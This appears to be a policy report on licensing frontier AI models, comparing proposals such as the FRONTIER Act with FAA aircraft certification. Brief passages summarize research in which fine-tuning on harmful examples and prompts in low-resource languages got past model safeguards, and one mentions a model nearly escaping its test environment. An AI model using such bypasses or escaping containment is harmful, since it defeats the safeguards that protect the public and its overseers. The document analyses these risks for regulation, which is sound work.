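Congress could reduce the problem and still use private inspectors. The department could assign IVOs to developers, as Anthropic suggested in June, and pay them with fees collected from the whole industry. Federal staff could carry out the first assessments while the market developed. The bill requires the Government Accountability Office to report every year on whether there are enough IVOs and how independent they are, so Congress would at least have warning if the market failed.

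### Where the plans stand in December 2026

None of these plans has become law. The House referred the FRONTIER Act, now H.R. 9925, to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of September. In a statement reprinted by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date, though she still wanted changes. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and cosponsor, wanted the committee to take up the bill in September and, after the Hugging Face break-in, to add rules on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Trahan and Don Beyer, another Virginia Democrat, then led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders (Trahan's office, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan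 Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026).

The White House preferred a voluntary approach. On September 29, leading AI executives signed an accord on model safety with President Trump, and that month Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Bessent's proposal had not produced a regulator by December.

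On November 19, Beyer, Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline for a separate bill (Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The same day, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, started a caucus on AI safety (Smalley, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, 2026). If the present Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before it ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill.

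## The case against a licensing gate

Many critics of licensing want AI regulated in some other way. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, wants a new federal agency that would enforce rules on every company offering AI. David Sacks, President Trump's AI czar until March 2026, would rely on lawsuits and customers to discipline AI companies. Both think that making developers wait for permission would fail or do more harm than good, but for different reasons. Some of the critics' factual claims date from 2023, and not all of them still hold.

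### Rules for uses

In 2023 IBM's Christina Montgomery asked the Senate to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. The same general-purpose model can draft a wedding speech and screen job applicants, but only the screening can unfairly deny someone a job. On this view, the law should place duties on the employer, and the agency that already polices hiring should enforce them. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a broad version of the argument. He would rely on agencies' existing powers, such as recalling defective products and acting against deceptive business practices, and leave much of the rest to the courts.

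A separate AI agency could also interfere with existing ones. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Neel Guha, Daniel Ho and colleagues examined licensing, disclosure, registration and auditing, and cautioned against rushing into heavy regulation that might prove technically or institutionally unworkable. Their Stanford HAI policy brief, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, warns that an AI "super-regulator" could have redundant or conflicting jurisdiction. The maker of a program that reads X-rays, for example, already needs FDA permission to sell it, and a second agency might reach a different decision about the same product. According to the brief, officials are also unlikely to apply a phrase like "dangerous capabilities" consistently without clear guidance. It recommends adverse event reports and outside audits under government oversight, which would let the government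 learn about risks and check companies' claims without a much larger staff. The FRONTIER Act contains versions of both.

Wheeler bases his objection on his experience running the FCC, which oversees more than three million licenses. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), he called licenses a blunt instrument. Broadcast licenses once carried expectations about fairness and a diversity of voices, but the industry got regulators to weaken or drop many of those expectations. Wheeler would write standards for the effects of AI, such as fraud and discrimination, and apply them to everyone who offers it, including small developers that a license for the most powerful models would miss. His example is Tickle Me Elmo, a toy that gave off a weak radio signal. The FCC limited the signal but did not tell the manufacturer how to design the toy.

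The Elmo toy is an odd example for an opponent of gates, because its maker, like the makers of phones and routers, has to establish that the product meets the FCC's limits before selling it. A standard that concerns only a product's effects can therefore still apply before release. Wheeler makes a good case for such standards, but his argument doesn't settle when a developer should have to meet them.

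Supporters of licensing reply that rules on uses work only if the authorities can find the user. They can find a bank, which has an address and a regulator, but someone who wants to build a biological weapon has already decided to break the law, and the developer may be the last company able to stop them. And no agency responsible for hiring, medicine or lending would have had a reason to inspect the internal tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

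Congress could adopt both approaches. Microsoft's 2023 plan left most applications to existing law and required licenses only for highly capable models. Wheeler himself thought the government should require developers of the most powerful models to use red teams, and he cited President Biden's executive order as proof that it could do so without licensing. That order has since been revoked, and an act of Congress would be harder to undo.

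### Models beyond an agency's reach

In June 2023, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that the government could not enforce a licensing law. They said malicious developers would ignore it, so officials would have to monitor data centers for large training runs. As training got cheaper, officials would have to monitor smaller and smaller runs, which would require increasingly intrusive surveillance and unprecedented international cooperation. Kapoor and Narayanan thought licensing would at most "buy a few years of time".

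They supported this with figures on cost. The cost of training an image classifier to a fixed standard had fallen 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Falcon, then one of the most capable open language models, had needed 384 chips for 60 days to train, which they priced at less than $1 million. That estimate depends on the lowest rental price they quoted, $1.44 an hour per chip. At the highest, $4.10, the cost would be about $2.3 million.

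Even at the higher price, Falcon is a poor guide to the cost of reaching the frontier. It had 40 billion weights and trained on a trillion tokens, which works out to about 2.4 × 10^23 operations. Leading models now take roughly 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). That is about 4,000 times as many as Falcon, and would cost about $1.4 billion on chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second and rent for $2 an hour.

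Kapoor and Narayanan were right, however, that any given level of ability soon becomes cheaper to reach. Sam Altman said that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had cost more than $100 million to train. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of V3, which beat the original GPT-4 on many standard tests. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. A license that limited GPT-4's abilities to a few companies would have worked for less than two years.

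An agency in 2026 would therefore have only a handful of companies to watch at the frontier, but developers elsewhere would soon match any model it held back. In June, Sacks put the American lead over China at only six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). Several Chinese companies publish their models' weights. If Sacks is right, blocking an American model might keep its abilities from the public for less than a year, after which anyone could download a Chinese model that did much the same.

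Wheeler compared unlicensed models to pirate radio. The FCC hunts for pirate stations with vehicles that trace their signals, and one it shut down was a laptop connected to a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. Pirate AI would be harder to find, because a model running on a private computer sends out no signal to trace. Wheeler also quoted a leaked Google email that said one person with "a beefy laptop" could now do training that had once taken a major research organization. That can be true of adapting a model that someone else has trained, including stripping out its safeguards, but not of training a leading model from scratch.

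Supporters of a gate can answer that a delay of several months is worth having. If a model can find flaws in widely used software, companies can spend those months fixing them, though the time would help much less against a new pathogen. The most capable developers, such as OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco, are also the easiest for an American agency to reach.

Foreign weights are harder to deal with. In August, Amodei supported testing open models as they approach the frontier. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Altman has proposed a US-led international forum that would certify countries and companies, using access to frontier models and markets as leverage. Neither idea would do much to stop a developer from giving away its weights on a server abroad. Congress could forbid American cloud companies to host uncleared models, and most businesses would then avoid those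 models, but criminals could still run them on their own machines.

Kapoor and Narayanan preferred openness, with a diverse group of academics, companies and nonprofits building and evaluating advanced models. They argued that thousands of apps that depend on a single model share its weaknesses, and that experience in computer security suggests people should deal with weaknesses openly. At present prices, a university can help evaluate a frontier model but cannot afford to train one, and openness works best for flaws that someone can still fix.

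### Queues and the race with China

Sacks attacked Amodei's proposals in August 2026, in an argument that Gavin Baker, an investor, had started. On a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, Baker had complained that Anthropic wanted only itself and the government to decide who could use very powerful AI. Amodei replied in a long post on X. He called it "a false choice" to say that a country must either concentrate AI in a few hands through regulation or distribute it widely. He wrote that fair institutions can spread power, much as courts protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does. He thought AI would tend to concentrate power even without regulation because it needs so much computing, and that publishing weights mostly shifts power to whoever has the chips. Ma (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* that he wanted rules that would constrain the frontier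 companies and leave room for open models.

Sacks answered that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", after the state motor vehicle departments where Americans wait in line for driver's licenses. Models would queue for testing and approval, which would handicap the United States against China, "which will not adopt the same constraints". He added that Amodei considered frontier AI too powerful to distribute, while he considered it too powerful to centralize, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*

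The harm from a queue depends on whether it keeps growing. If every review took two months, each American model would reach customers two months late. That would cut a lead of six to nine months to between four and seven, but the lead would not keep shrinking, because developers could train their next models while they waited. If companies submitted 20 models a year and the agency could review only 17, then after three years a new model would have nine others ahead of it. Reviewing those nine would take more than six months, which would use up most or all of the lead. A gate on training, which Amodei proposed in November, could do more damage because it would slow development itself.

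Congress faced a similar queue at the FDA in 1992, when it let the agency charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers. Approval times for standard new drugs roughly halved over the next decade. AI companies could easily afford such fees, but a licensing agency might struggle to find enough qualified reviewers.

Sacks is only partly right about China. Kahn, who edits Fortune's AI coverage, noted that China has stricter rules than the United States on labeling AI-generated content. Since 2023 China has also required companies to register many public chatbots and pass a security assessment before launch. These assessments mainly cover what a chatbot may say and don't replace tests for biological or hacking risks, but they are still a gate, and Chinese developers have kept close to American ones despite it. In *An open letter to David Sacks*, Marcus agreed that China was closing the gap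 but denied that excessive American regulation was the cause. He wanted the United States to consider working with China on AI.

Kahn also compared AI with other regulated industries. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, most people support licensing drivers, and the United States won the Cold War while strictly regulating nuclear material. These examples show that an industry can thrive under regulation, but they do less to support approval of each model. A restaurant needs a permit to open but no approval for a new dish, so it resembles a licensed developer that may release any model it likes. AI developers also face a risk that restaurants don't, because their customers can download competing models from China. The government built its nuclear weapons outside the licensing system for civilian reactors, which would be a precedent for exempting AI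 models built for national security. Kahn raised that idea and thought it was probably bad.

Amodei shares some of Sacks's concern about China. In his November essay, he wrote that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first, and he again called for coordinating with China on safety while keeping export controls. He also welcomed White House steps toward an incident hotline with China. His answer to the problem of queues depends heavily on the export controls. If they delay Chinese developers by more than a review delays American ones, the United States can require the review without losing ground to China. If smugglers get enough chips past the controls, Sacks has the better argument about speed.

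Sacks would let developers decide whether to build superintelligence. In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they could agree not to build it if they feared it (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). But he said they should stop asking for an antitrust waiver and for an approval process that would replace product liability. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he described fears about AI as "becoming a panic". Lawsuits and lost customers punish a company that sells a faulty product, but they are a weak restraint when the damage could exceed the company's value. A voluntary slowdown can also collapse if one competitor refuses to join.

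Sacks also accuses Anthropic of seeking rules that only it could easily follow, and he said in October that its draft bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", but that some of its ideas "could be reasonable" for true frontier companies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Amodei replies that the laws Anthropic has backed exempt smaller companies, and that Anthropic wants more rigorous tests for frontier models than for less advanced ones.

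Congress has so far done little that Sacks would object to. Republicans followed Trump in resisting regulation, Stanton reported, but Democrats take control of both chambers in January and their leaders want a bill.

### Watching models after release

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks regulators should worry less about what a model can do in a test and more about what it does in use. He published *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (Stoica, 2026) in May 2026, when the Trump administration was reportedly considering federal review of new models before release. Every person is capable of crime, he wrote, but the law punishes the act instead of locking everyone up beforehand. He also argued that testers would have to foresee every harmful task a model might be given, every setting it might operate in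 and every tool it might use, including tools not yet invented.

He proposed an "AI Safety Management System" based on continuous, independent assessment of how AI systems behave in the real world. A company's duties would increase with a system's impact, autonomy and exposure. Companies that monitored their systems in good faith, disclosed incidents and fixed problems quickly would get safe harbors. Anything illegal for a human would remain illegal when an AI system did it or made it possible, and regulation would go no further.

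Stoica is right that test results go out of date, since a developer can connect a model to a new tool a week after the review. Even scholars who take approval seriously share some of his doubts. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell concluded that approval regulation would suit frontier AI poorly if governments applied it simplistically.

Stoica's comparison of AI with people, however, supports more control beforehand than he suggests. His examples of well-governed human activities are driving, practicing medicine and operating critical infrastructure. A doctor who has never harmed anyone still needs a license to treat patients, and few people would compare that to prison. Stoica does include "baseline qualifications" among the ways society governs people, and he would keep testing and certification before release as a baseline for AI. But he does not say what happens to a model that falls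 short. If its developer could not release it, his proposal would include a gate as well as better supervision afterward.

The law also restricts some dangerous capabilities before anyone commits a crime. An American laboratory cannot keep anthrax bacteria without registering with the government, however good its intentions. The threat of prison deters most people, but nobody knows how to deter a model that may be running in thousands of copies.

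The FAA ordered airlines to adopt safety management systems in 2015 and extended the requirement to manufacturers such as Boeing in 2024. Under these systems, companies must look for hazards in their daily work and correct them before they cause an accident. The FAA added this duty without dropping any of its certificates. An AI agency could likewise require both a test before release and monitoring afterward, provided it had standards for judging the results.

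Stoica has business interests on both sides of his proposal. He is executive chairman of Arena, which ranks AI models by how people rate their answers, and continuous evaluation could bring it customers. He holds the same post at Databricks, which sells AI tools to businesses and might have to submit to the assessments.

Continuous assessment also requires inspectors to observe the model in use, which they cannot do once people run downloaded weights on their own machines. Stoica does not want continuous evaluation to put open-source developers at a disadvantage to their larger rivals. Yet for a dangerous open model, a review before publication may be the only one that could prevent harm.

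## What an AI certificate would cover

An agency with the power to block a model would first have to decide what its certificate would cover. For the 787, the FAA separately approves the design, the factory and each finished airplane, and it also certifies airlines, pilots and airports. Each of these has a counterpart in AI, but the AI certificate would often have to guarantee something quite different.

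| Aviation certificate | What it guarantees | What the AI version would have to guarantee | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type certificate (a design) | The design meets the safety rules and is safe for its category | The model, with its safeguards, stays below an agreed level of danger | Nobody can work out a model's behavior from its weights, and it has no category |
| Production certificate (a factory) | Every copy will match the approved design | The developer trains models as it claims to and keeps the weights secure | Copying is trivial, and each training run creates a new design |
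| Airworthiness certificate (one aircraft) | This airplane matches the design and is fit to fly | The version in service is the one the agency tested | Developers can change the software around the weights at any time |
| Operating certificate (an airline) | The airline has the right equipment and can operate safely | The deployer can supervise the model and stop it | A deployer may be two people with an online account |
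| Airman certificate (a person) | The holder has the skill and health for a particular job | A user is trustworthy, or an engineer is competent | The most dangerous users may be highly skilled |
| Airport certificate (a place) | The airport has the right equipment and can operate safely | The data center protects weights and knows its customers | Published or stolen weights can run elsewhere |

### The model and the process that made it

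Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, an applicant for a type certificate submits the design, test reports and calculations to show that the aircraft meets the rules. The FAA can accept a design that misses an airworthiness rule if other features make it equally safe. Engineers can do much of this work by calculation, such as working out from the drawings how much load a wing will bear. A model's weights specify it at least as completely as drawings specify an airplane, but nobody can calculate from them whether the model will help someone make nerve gas, so an AI type certificate would depend almost entirely on tests.

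The agency would also have to decide what to test. If a model is safe only with a separate filter that blocks questions about pathogens, a certificate could cover the two together while the developer keeps the weights on its own servers. But if the developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the filter, so the agency would have to test the model alone, preferably after trying to remove any safeguards the developer had trained into it. The same model could deserve approval for one kind of release but not the other.

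Some of the FAA's testing rules would carry over to AI better than others. An applicant may not change an aircraft between showing that it complies and handing it to the FAA for testing. An AI agency would need a similar rule that lasts until release, or a developer could submit one version and release another. The FAA also requires at least 150 hours of flying to show that a new aircraft is reliable, or 300 if it has a new type of turbine engine. A developer running 1,000 copies of a model could log 300 hours in 18 minutes, so a minimum number of hours would show little about the model's reliability.

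The production certificate would matter less for AI. The U.S. Code describes it as authorizing the production of a "duplicate" of an approved aircraft. No two airplanes come out of a factory exactly alike, so Boeing has to check its suppliers, set aside faulty parts and flight-test every airplane it builds. A weights file can be copied exactly, and a computer can confirm that two copies match by calculating a short fingerprint, called a hash, from each file, because changing even one weight would change the hash.

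An AI production certificate would cover training and security. An inspector could check where the training data came from, whether the developer kept proper records of the training run, and how well it protected the weights from thieves and disloyal employees. Anthropic proposes some of this in its June framework, which would require developers to test their defenses regularly and tell the government what kinds of weakness they found.

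However, a good training process is weaker evidence of a safe product than a good factory is. After Boeing has built 100 sound 787s, it has strong evidence that the next one will be sound. A developer that has trained several safe models will probably make the next one larger or train it in a new way, so the earlier models are a less reliable guide to its safety.

The difficult part of issuing an AI airworthiness certificate would be checking the software around the model's weights. A developer could loosen a filter or rewrite the system prompt without changing the weights, and comparing fingerprints of the weights would not detect this. Inspectors would need a record of the whole configuration and a way to learn when it changed.

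### Deployers, people and data centers

The United States Code's *Air carrier operating certificates* confines an airline to named places and routes. An AI operating certificate could similarly limit a hospital to using a model to summarize records, and require it to keep logs and have staff who can switch the model off. But an agency could not inspect every deployer, because anyone with a credit card can build a product on a frontier model.

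Aviation law uses size thresholds to exempt some small operators. The United States Code's *Airport operating certificates* (2023) applies to airports that serve airliners with at least 31 seats and, outside Alaska, to airports with scheduled flights on aircraft with 10 to 30 seats. An AI law could likewise require certificates only for deployers that connect a model to dangerous equipment or run it with reduced safeguards. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, has no federal certificate for deployers and leaves states free to regulate them.

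The U.S. Code requires pilots to qualify for a certificate. Requiring the same of every AI user would be unreasonable, since it would include people who only want help with a recipe. A certificate might make sense for users of a model that can design pathogens, if access were limited to vetted biologists. But a pilot's license mainly screens out incompetent applicants, while a license to use a dangerous model would have to screen out malicious ones, who might easily pass a biology exam. Background checks and records of what each user did would be more useful than an exam.

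Engineers are a closer match to pilots. An aircraft manufacturer must use a licensed pilot for certification flights, and an AI agency could require a licensed engineer to supervise tests of dangerous capabilities. The airman certificate might also suit some AI systems better than the type certificate. A system that works by itself as a bookkeeper or programmer is doing a person's job, so an agency could examine it for that job and repeat the exam as the system changed.

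In 2023, Microsoft proposed licensing data centers. An airport can protect the public because airliners cannot easily land elsewhere. A certified data center could have similar control over the largest training runs, because few facilities can handle them, but it would have much less control over the running of a finished model. None of the three proposals compared below includes such a certificate. S. 2938, the testing bill in the U.S. Senate, would only have the energy secretary outline ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing automatically.

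### Fine-tuning and added tools

Aircraft change after certification too, and the FAA's approval process depends on the size of the change. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, strength, reliability or anything else that affects airworthiness. The FAA can let a manufacturer approve minor changes by an agreed method without first submitting the data. Any other change is major, and the applicant has to show that the change and the areas it affects meet the rules. If a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate practically the whole aircraft again, the manufacturer needs a new type certificate.

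The original manufacturer can have a major change approved by amending its type certificate, as Boeing did for the 737 MAX, or by getting a supplemental one. Other companies need a supplemental certificate, as the FAA's *Supplemental Type Certificates* explains. For example, a firm that wants to turn old airliners into freighters by cutting a large cargo door in the side has to show that the fuselage is still strong enough, but it doesn't have to certify the engines again.

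The AI counterpart of that firm is a company that fine-tunes someone else's model, meaning it trains the weights further on its own material. Fine-tuning costs very little compared with the original training. Training a model with a trillion weights on 50 trillion tokens takes 3 × 10^26 operations. Fine-tuning it on another 100 million tokens would take 6 × 10^20, or 1/500,000 as many. That would cost less than $1,000 on chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second and rent for $2 an hour.

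In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues overcame the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, and found that even fine-tuning on harmless material could weaken a model's safeguards by accident. The freighter company knows that its door has not altered the engines, but fine-tuning can alter weights that the model uses for many different tasks. Nobody can say in advance which behaviors will be unaffected, so a cautious agency would have to repeat all the safety tests.

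An agency could not do that for every customer who fine-tunes a model. It could instead test the developer's fine-tuning service once, by trying to make the model as dangerous as the service allows. If the result was safe enough, customers could fine-tune through the service without further approval. The FRONTIER Act takes a step in this direction by listing a new fine-tuning capability as an example of a "substantial modification", along with publishing weights and adding a new feature. The developer would have to publish a new report when it made such a change, but would not need approval. Testing the service cannot work for published weights, because people can modify them without using it.

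Added tools are easier to handle, and aviation's rule for design changes is a useful model. A change automatically counts as significant if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold, and the applicant then usually has to meet current rules for the affected parts. An AI certificate could list its assumptions, such as that the model cannot run programs or reach the internet. Connecting the model to a tool that let it do either would require another review, but rewriting its instructions to make it more polite would not.

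The two bills are vague about outsiders who modify models. S. 2938 covers anyone who "substantially modifies" a system above its compute threshold, but it doesn't define the phrase. A hospital that fine-tuned a downloaded frontier model might have to join the federal testing program before offering it to other hospitals, or pay at least $1 million a day. The FRONTIER Act counts both the original training and any later fine-tuning toward its threshold. Read literally, it could make a company that spent $1,000 on fine-tuning a "frontier developer", which must report on the model and any serious incidents. But a court might decide that only the company that did most of the training had "trained" the model.

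The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would normally cover modified versions of a model, but they would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. Someone unconnected to the developer who downloaded and altered the weights might not have to comply. An airworthiness directive, by contrast, applies to anyone who flies the aircraft.

A certified model could also become unsafe even if it isn't changed, because attackers find new methods. In 2001, five years after a fuel tank explosion destroyed TWA Flight 800 and killed 230 people, the FAA ordered manufacturers to review the fuel tanks of large jet and turboprop airliners, including designs it had certified as far back as 1958. They had 18 months to find possible ignition sources and develop fixes. An AI agency would need similar authority to reopen old approvals, and would probably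 need to set a much shorter deadline.

### Operating limits

A type certificate includes operating limitations, such as a maximum weight and speed, which the owner receives in the flight manual. The FAA has therefore found the 787 safe only within its limits. The agency also certifies restricted-category aircraft for special purposes such as crop spraying, frost control and spotting fish, so a plane that would be unsuitable as an airliner can still be certified for spraying crops.

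A general-purpose model has no limits comparable to an aircraft's, since its developer sells it for almost any use. Developers publish usage policies that forbid some uses, such as building weapons. But pilots have a strong reason to obey a speed limit, because exceeding it risks a fatal crash, while someone who wants a pathogen has no such reason to follow a usage policy.

Limits also make aircraft easier to test. If a wing holds at two speeds, engineers can use physics to predict what it will do at speeds in between. AI models are less predictable. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues at Brown University found that GPT-4 would often answer harmful requests in Zulu and other less common languages after refusing them in English. An agency that certified a model for "general use" would vouch for its behavior in situations nobody had tested.

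A better approach would be to limit the conditions of use. A certificate might allow a model to work for up to eight hours without human review, in groups of no more than 20 copies, on computers with no internet access. The agency could test those conditions, and the developer could enforce them on its own servers. As evidence accumulated, the agency could relax them.

Aviation's provisional type certificate is a precedent for this. One version lasts 12 months and requires the manufacturer to have flown a prototype for at least 100 hours. Where the manufacturer hasn't yet established a limit, it must set restrictions instead. Provisionally certified aircraft fly chiefly for testing, crew training and demonstrations. A provisional AI certificate could allow a small release to selected customers, which would answer the objection that licensing keeps developers from learning how people use their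 models.

Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would describe each model's intended use and any general restrictions in their reports, but would not need anyone's approval for either. The commerce secretary could impose limits only in an emergency, after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could restrict a model to particular people or purposes, or allow it only with specified safeguards. Among S. 2938, Anthropic's framework and the FRONTIER Act, this power is the closest equivalent to the FAA's operating limitations.

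### Two developers under three proposals

Two hypothetical companies have each trained a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Over three years, the larger company had $8 billion in revenue and spent $15 billion on AI, while the smaller had $200 million in revenue and spent $1.5 billion. The smaller company could afford such a model because the final training run would cost about $420 million at the chip speed and price used above.

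| Proposal | The larger company | The smaller company |
|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | Join the federal testing program; hand over code, training data and weights on request | The same |
| Anthropic's framework | Safety framework, system cards, risk reports every six months, an independent evaluator, a security program, incident reports within 15 days | Nothing, unless it spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in a single year |
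| FRONTIER Act | Model reports, incident reports within 72 hours, a safety framework, registration, a yearly audit, regular reports on internal use, a licensed inspector | The same, but without the licensed inspector |

S. 2938 treats the companies alike because its only criterion is training compute. But the minimum fine for a year of violations would be $365 million, about 14% of the larger company's average annual revenue and more than five times the smaller one's.

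The financial tests in Anthropic's framework are annual, so the timing of the smaller company's spending matters. If it spent $500 million each year, it would have no duties. If it spent $150 million, then $300 million, then $1.05 billion, the framework would cover it in the third year, although the total is the same. A fast-growing start-up is more likely to follow the second pattern. The framework would cover the larger company regardless of timing, since it must have spent at least $5 billion in one of the three years.

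The FRONTIER Act would count revenue and spending over the previous 36 months, recalculated on the first day of every month. Both companies would have to hire an outside auditor to check whether they had followed their own safety frameworks. Only the larger one would need a licensed inspector to judge whether its framework was good enough. The smaller company could therefore pass its audit by following a weak framework, unless the Commerce Department's minimum requirements ruled that framework out.

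Suppose both models are ready for release. Both companies would have to be up to date with their duties under S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act, and the larger one might also need a system card under Anthropic's framework. Unless the government had already intervened, neither company would have to wait for anyone to find its model safe before releasing it, so none of these plans includes the equivalent of a type certificate.

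### What the proposals leave out

None of the three proposals would license individual engineers, though Yoshua Bengio asked the Senate in 2023 to license people as well as companies. Anthropic's proposal would require each developer to name the executive responsible for its safety framework, and the FRONTIER Act would require a lead auditor to sign the audit, but neither person would need a license. An aircraft mechanic who signs off a bad repair can lose the certificate and the right to do that work for any employer, which is a strong reason to refuse an order to cut corners. The whistleblower protections in Anthropic's proposal would help an engineer report a problem, but they wouldn't make a release depend on the engineer's signature. A licensing exam would be hard to write because the field has not agreed on what a competent AI safety engineer must know.

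The proposals also lack an independent accident investigator like the NTSB. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could order a special assessment after a serious incident at one of the largest developers. A licensed inspector would carry it out, possibly the same one that had judged the developer's safeguards adequate. The department would have licensed that inspector, so it might be reluctant to accept that the inspector had failed. The NTSB is independent of the FAA and blamed it for missing the 787's battery problem. Federal law also bars people who sue for damages from using the board's reports as evidence, which helps keep the board out of disputes over who should pay.

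The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's framework include compulsory reports like aviation's, but with longer deadlines. The holder of a type certificate generally has 24 hours to tell the FAA after determining that a defect has caused an engine failure, a fire or certain other problems, even if nobody was hurt. The proposals lack aviation's protected voluntary reporting. Since 1976, pilots, mechanics and controllers have been able to send accounts of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The FAA generally can't use these reports to punish anyone, except in cases involving accidents or crimes, and people who report an unintentional violation promptly can often avoid a penalty.

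The FRONTIER Act would let developers and members of the public report serious incidents confidentially. But a report could go to state attorneys general who had opted in, and they could sue the developer for breaking the act's transparency and reporting rules. The bill offers no immunity for reporting. An engineer who noticed that a model had nearly escaped its test environment might therefore hesitate to put it in writing. Congress could assign a body with no enforcement powers to collect such accounts, as NASA does for aviation, and still require developers to report serious incidents to the regulator.

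The last omission is mutual recognition. The FAA can certify a foreign aircraft without repeating all the work if the United States has an agreement with the country where it was designed. That country's regulator certifies that it has examined and tested the aircraft and found it meets American rules or equivalent ones. European regulators certified the Airbus A350 in September 2014, and the FAA did so about six weeks later.

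Without similar agreements for AI, a developer could have to repeat much the same biological weapons tests for several governments, and each additional group of testers would increase the risk of dangerous findings leaking. The EU's AI Act does not require model approvals, so the EU currently has none for an American agency to recognize. Governments could begin by agreeing on test methods and accepting each other's results. That would be easiest among allies. An American agency would be much less willing to rely on a Chinese regulator's test of a Chinese model, even though Americans could download the weights without waiting for either government.

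## Whether a model can be certified before technical standards exist

Before an agency can certify a model, it needs a rule that sets how safe the model must be and an agreed way to show that the model meets it. Aviation has both for ordinary equipment, but for equipment that uses machine learning, it has the rule and is still working out how to show compliance. Frontier AI has neither, though researchers can test for some dangers much better than for others.

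### The one-in-a-billion rule

The main federal rule on the safety of airliner systems is section 25.1309 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It covers most equipment on the airplane, from the autopilot to the electrical system, and allows failures to be more frequent if their effects are milder. The FAA's guidance on the rule, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), gives numerical probabilities for each category of failure severity.

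| Severity | Typical effects | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | An overloaded crew, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane | About 1 in a billion |

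The FAA's limit of one failure per billion flight hours for each kind of catastrophic system failure dates from the certification of Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators reckoned that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. They wanted Concorde's systems to cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours. To make the analysis manageable, they assumed that an airplane's systems could fail catastrophically in no more than 100 ways and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave each a limit of one in a billion hours. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982. It does not treat the figure as a goal for the accident rate.

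The rule also forbids any design in which a single failure would be catastrophic. With narrow exceptions, engineers have to assume that any one part will fail during a flight, however reliable it is, and show that the airplane would survive.

A thousand airliners that each fly 4,000 hours a year log a total of 4 million hours, so a failure with a one-in-a-billion chance per hour would happen about once in 250 years. At the same rate, a million copies of an AI model running around the clock would log almost 9 billion hours a year and cause about nine catastrophes. An AI agency would need a target for all the copies together, so someone would have to decide how many catastrophes per century are acceptable. None of the main American proposals sets such a number.

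### Why testing alone cannot show it

Suppose a failure has probability p in each hour of flight. The chance of flying n hours without seeing it is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, an engineer needs enough hours without a failure to bring that chance down to 5%:

e^(−pn) = 0.05, so n = ln(20) / p ≈ 3 / p

Showing that failures happen less than once in a billion hours therefore takes three billion hours of flying without a failure. A hundred airplanes flying nonstop would need about 3,400 years, and a single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. The 300 hours of flying that the FAA requires of an aircraft with a new type of turbine engine would, by themselves, show only that failures happen less than once in 100 hours.

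Engineers get around the problem with redundancy. Suppose an airplane can fly on either of two hydraulic pumps, and each pump fails once in 100,000 hours. Demonstrating that rate takes about 300,000 hours without a failure, which engineers can accumulate on test rigs and other aircraft. If the pumps fail independently, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But contaminated fluid could stop both at once. The FAA therefore counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show they are independent.

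Redundancy does little for software, because every copy of a program contains the same mistakes. A complex program also has too many possible states to test them all. For such systems, the FAA accepts "development assurance", which is evidence that the engineers used a process that finds and corrects mistakes.

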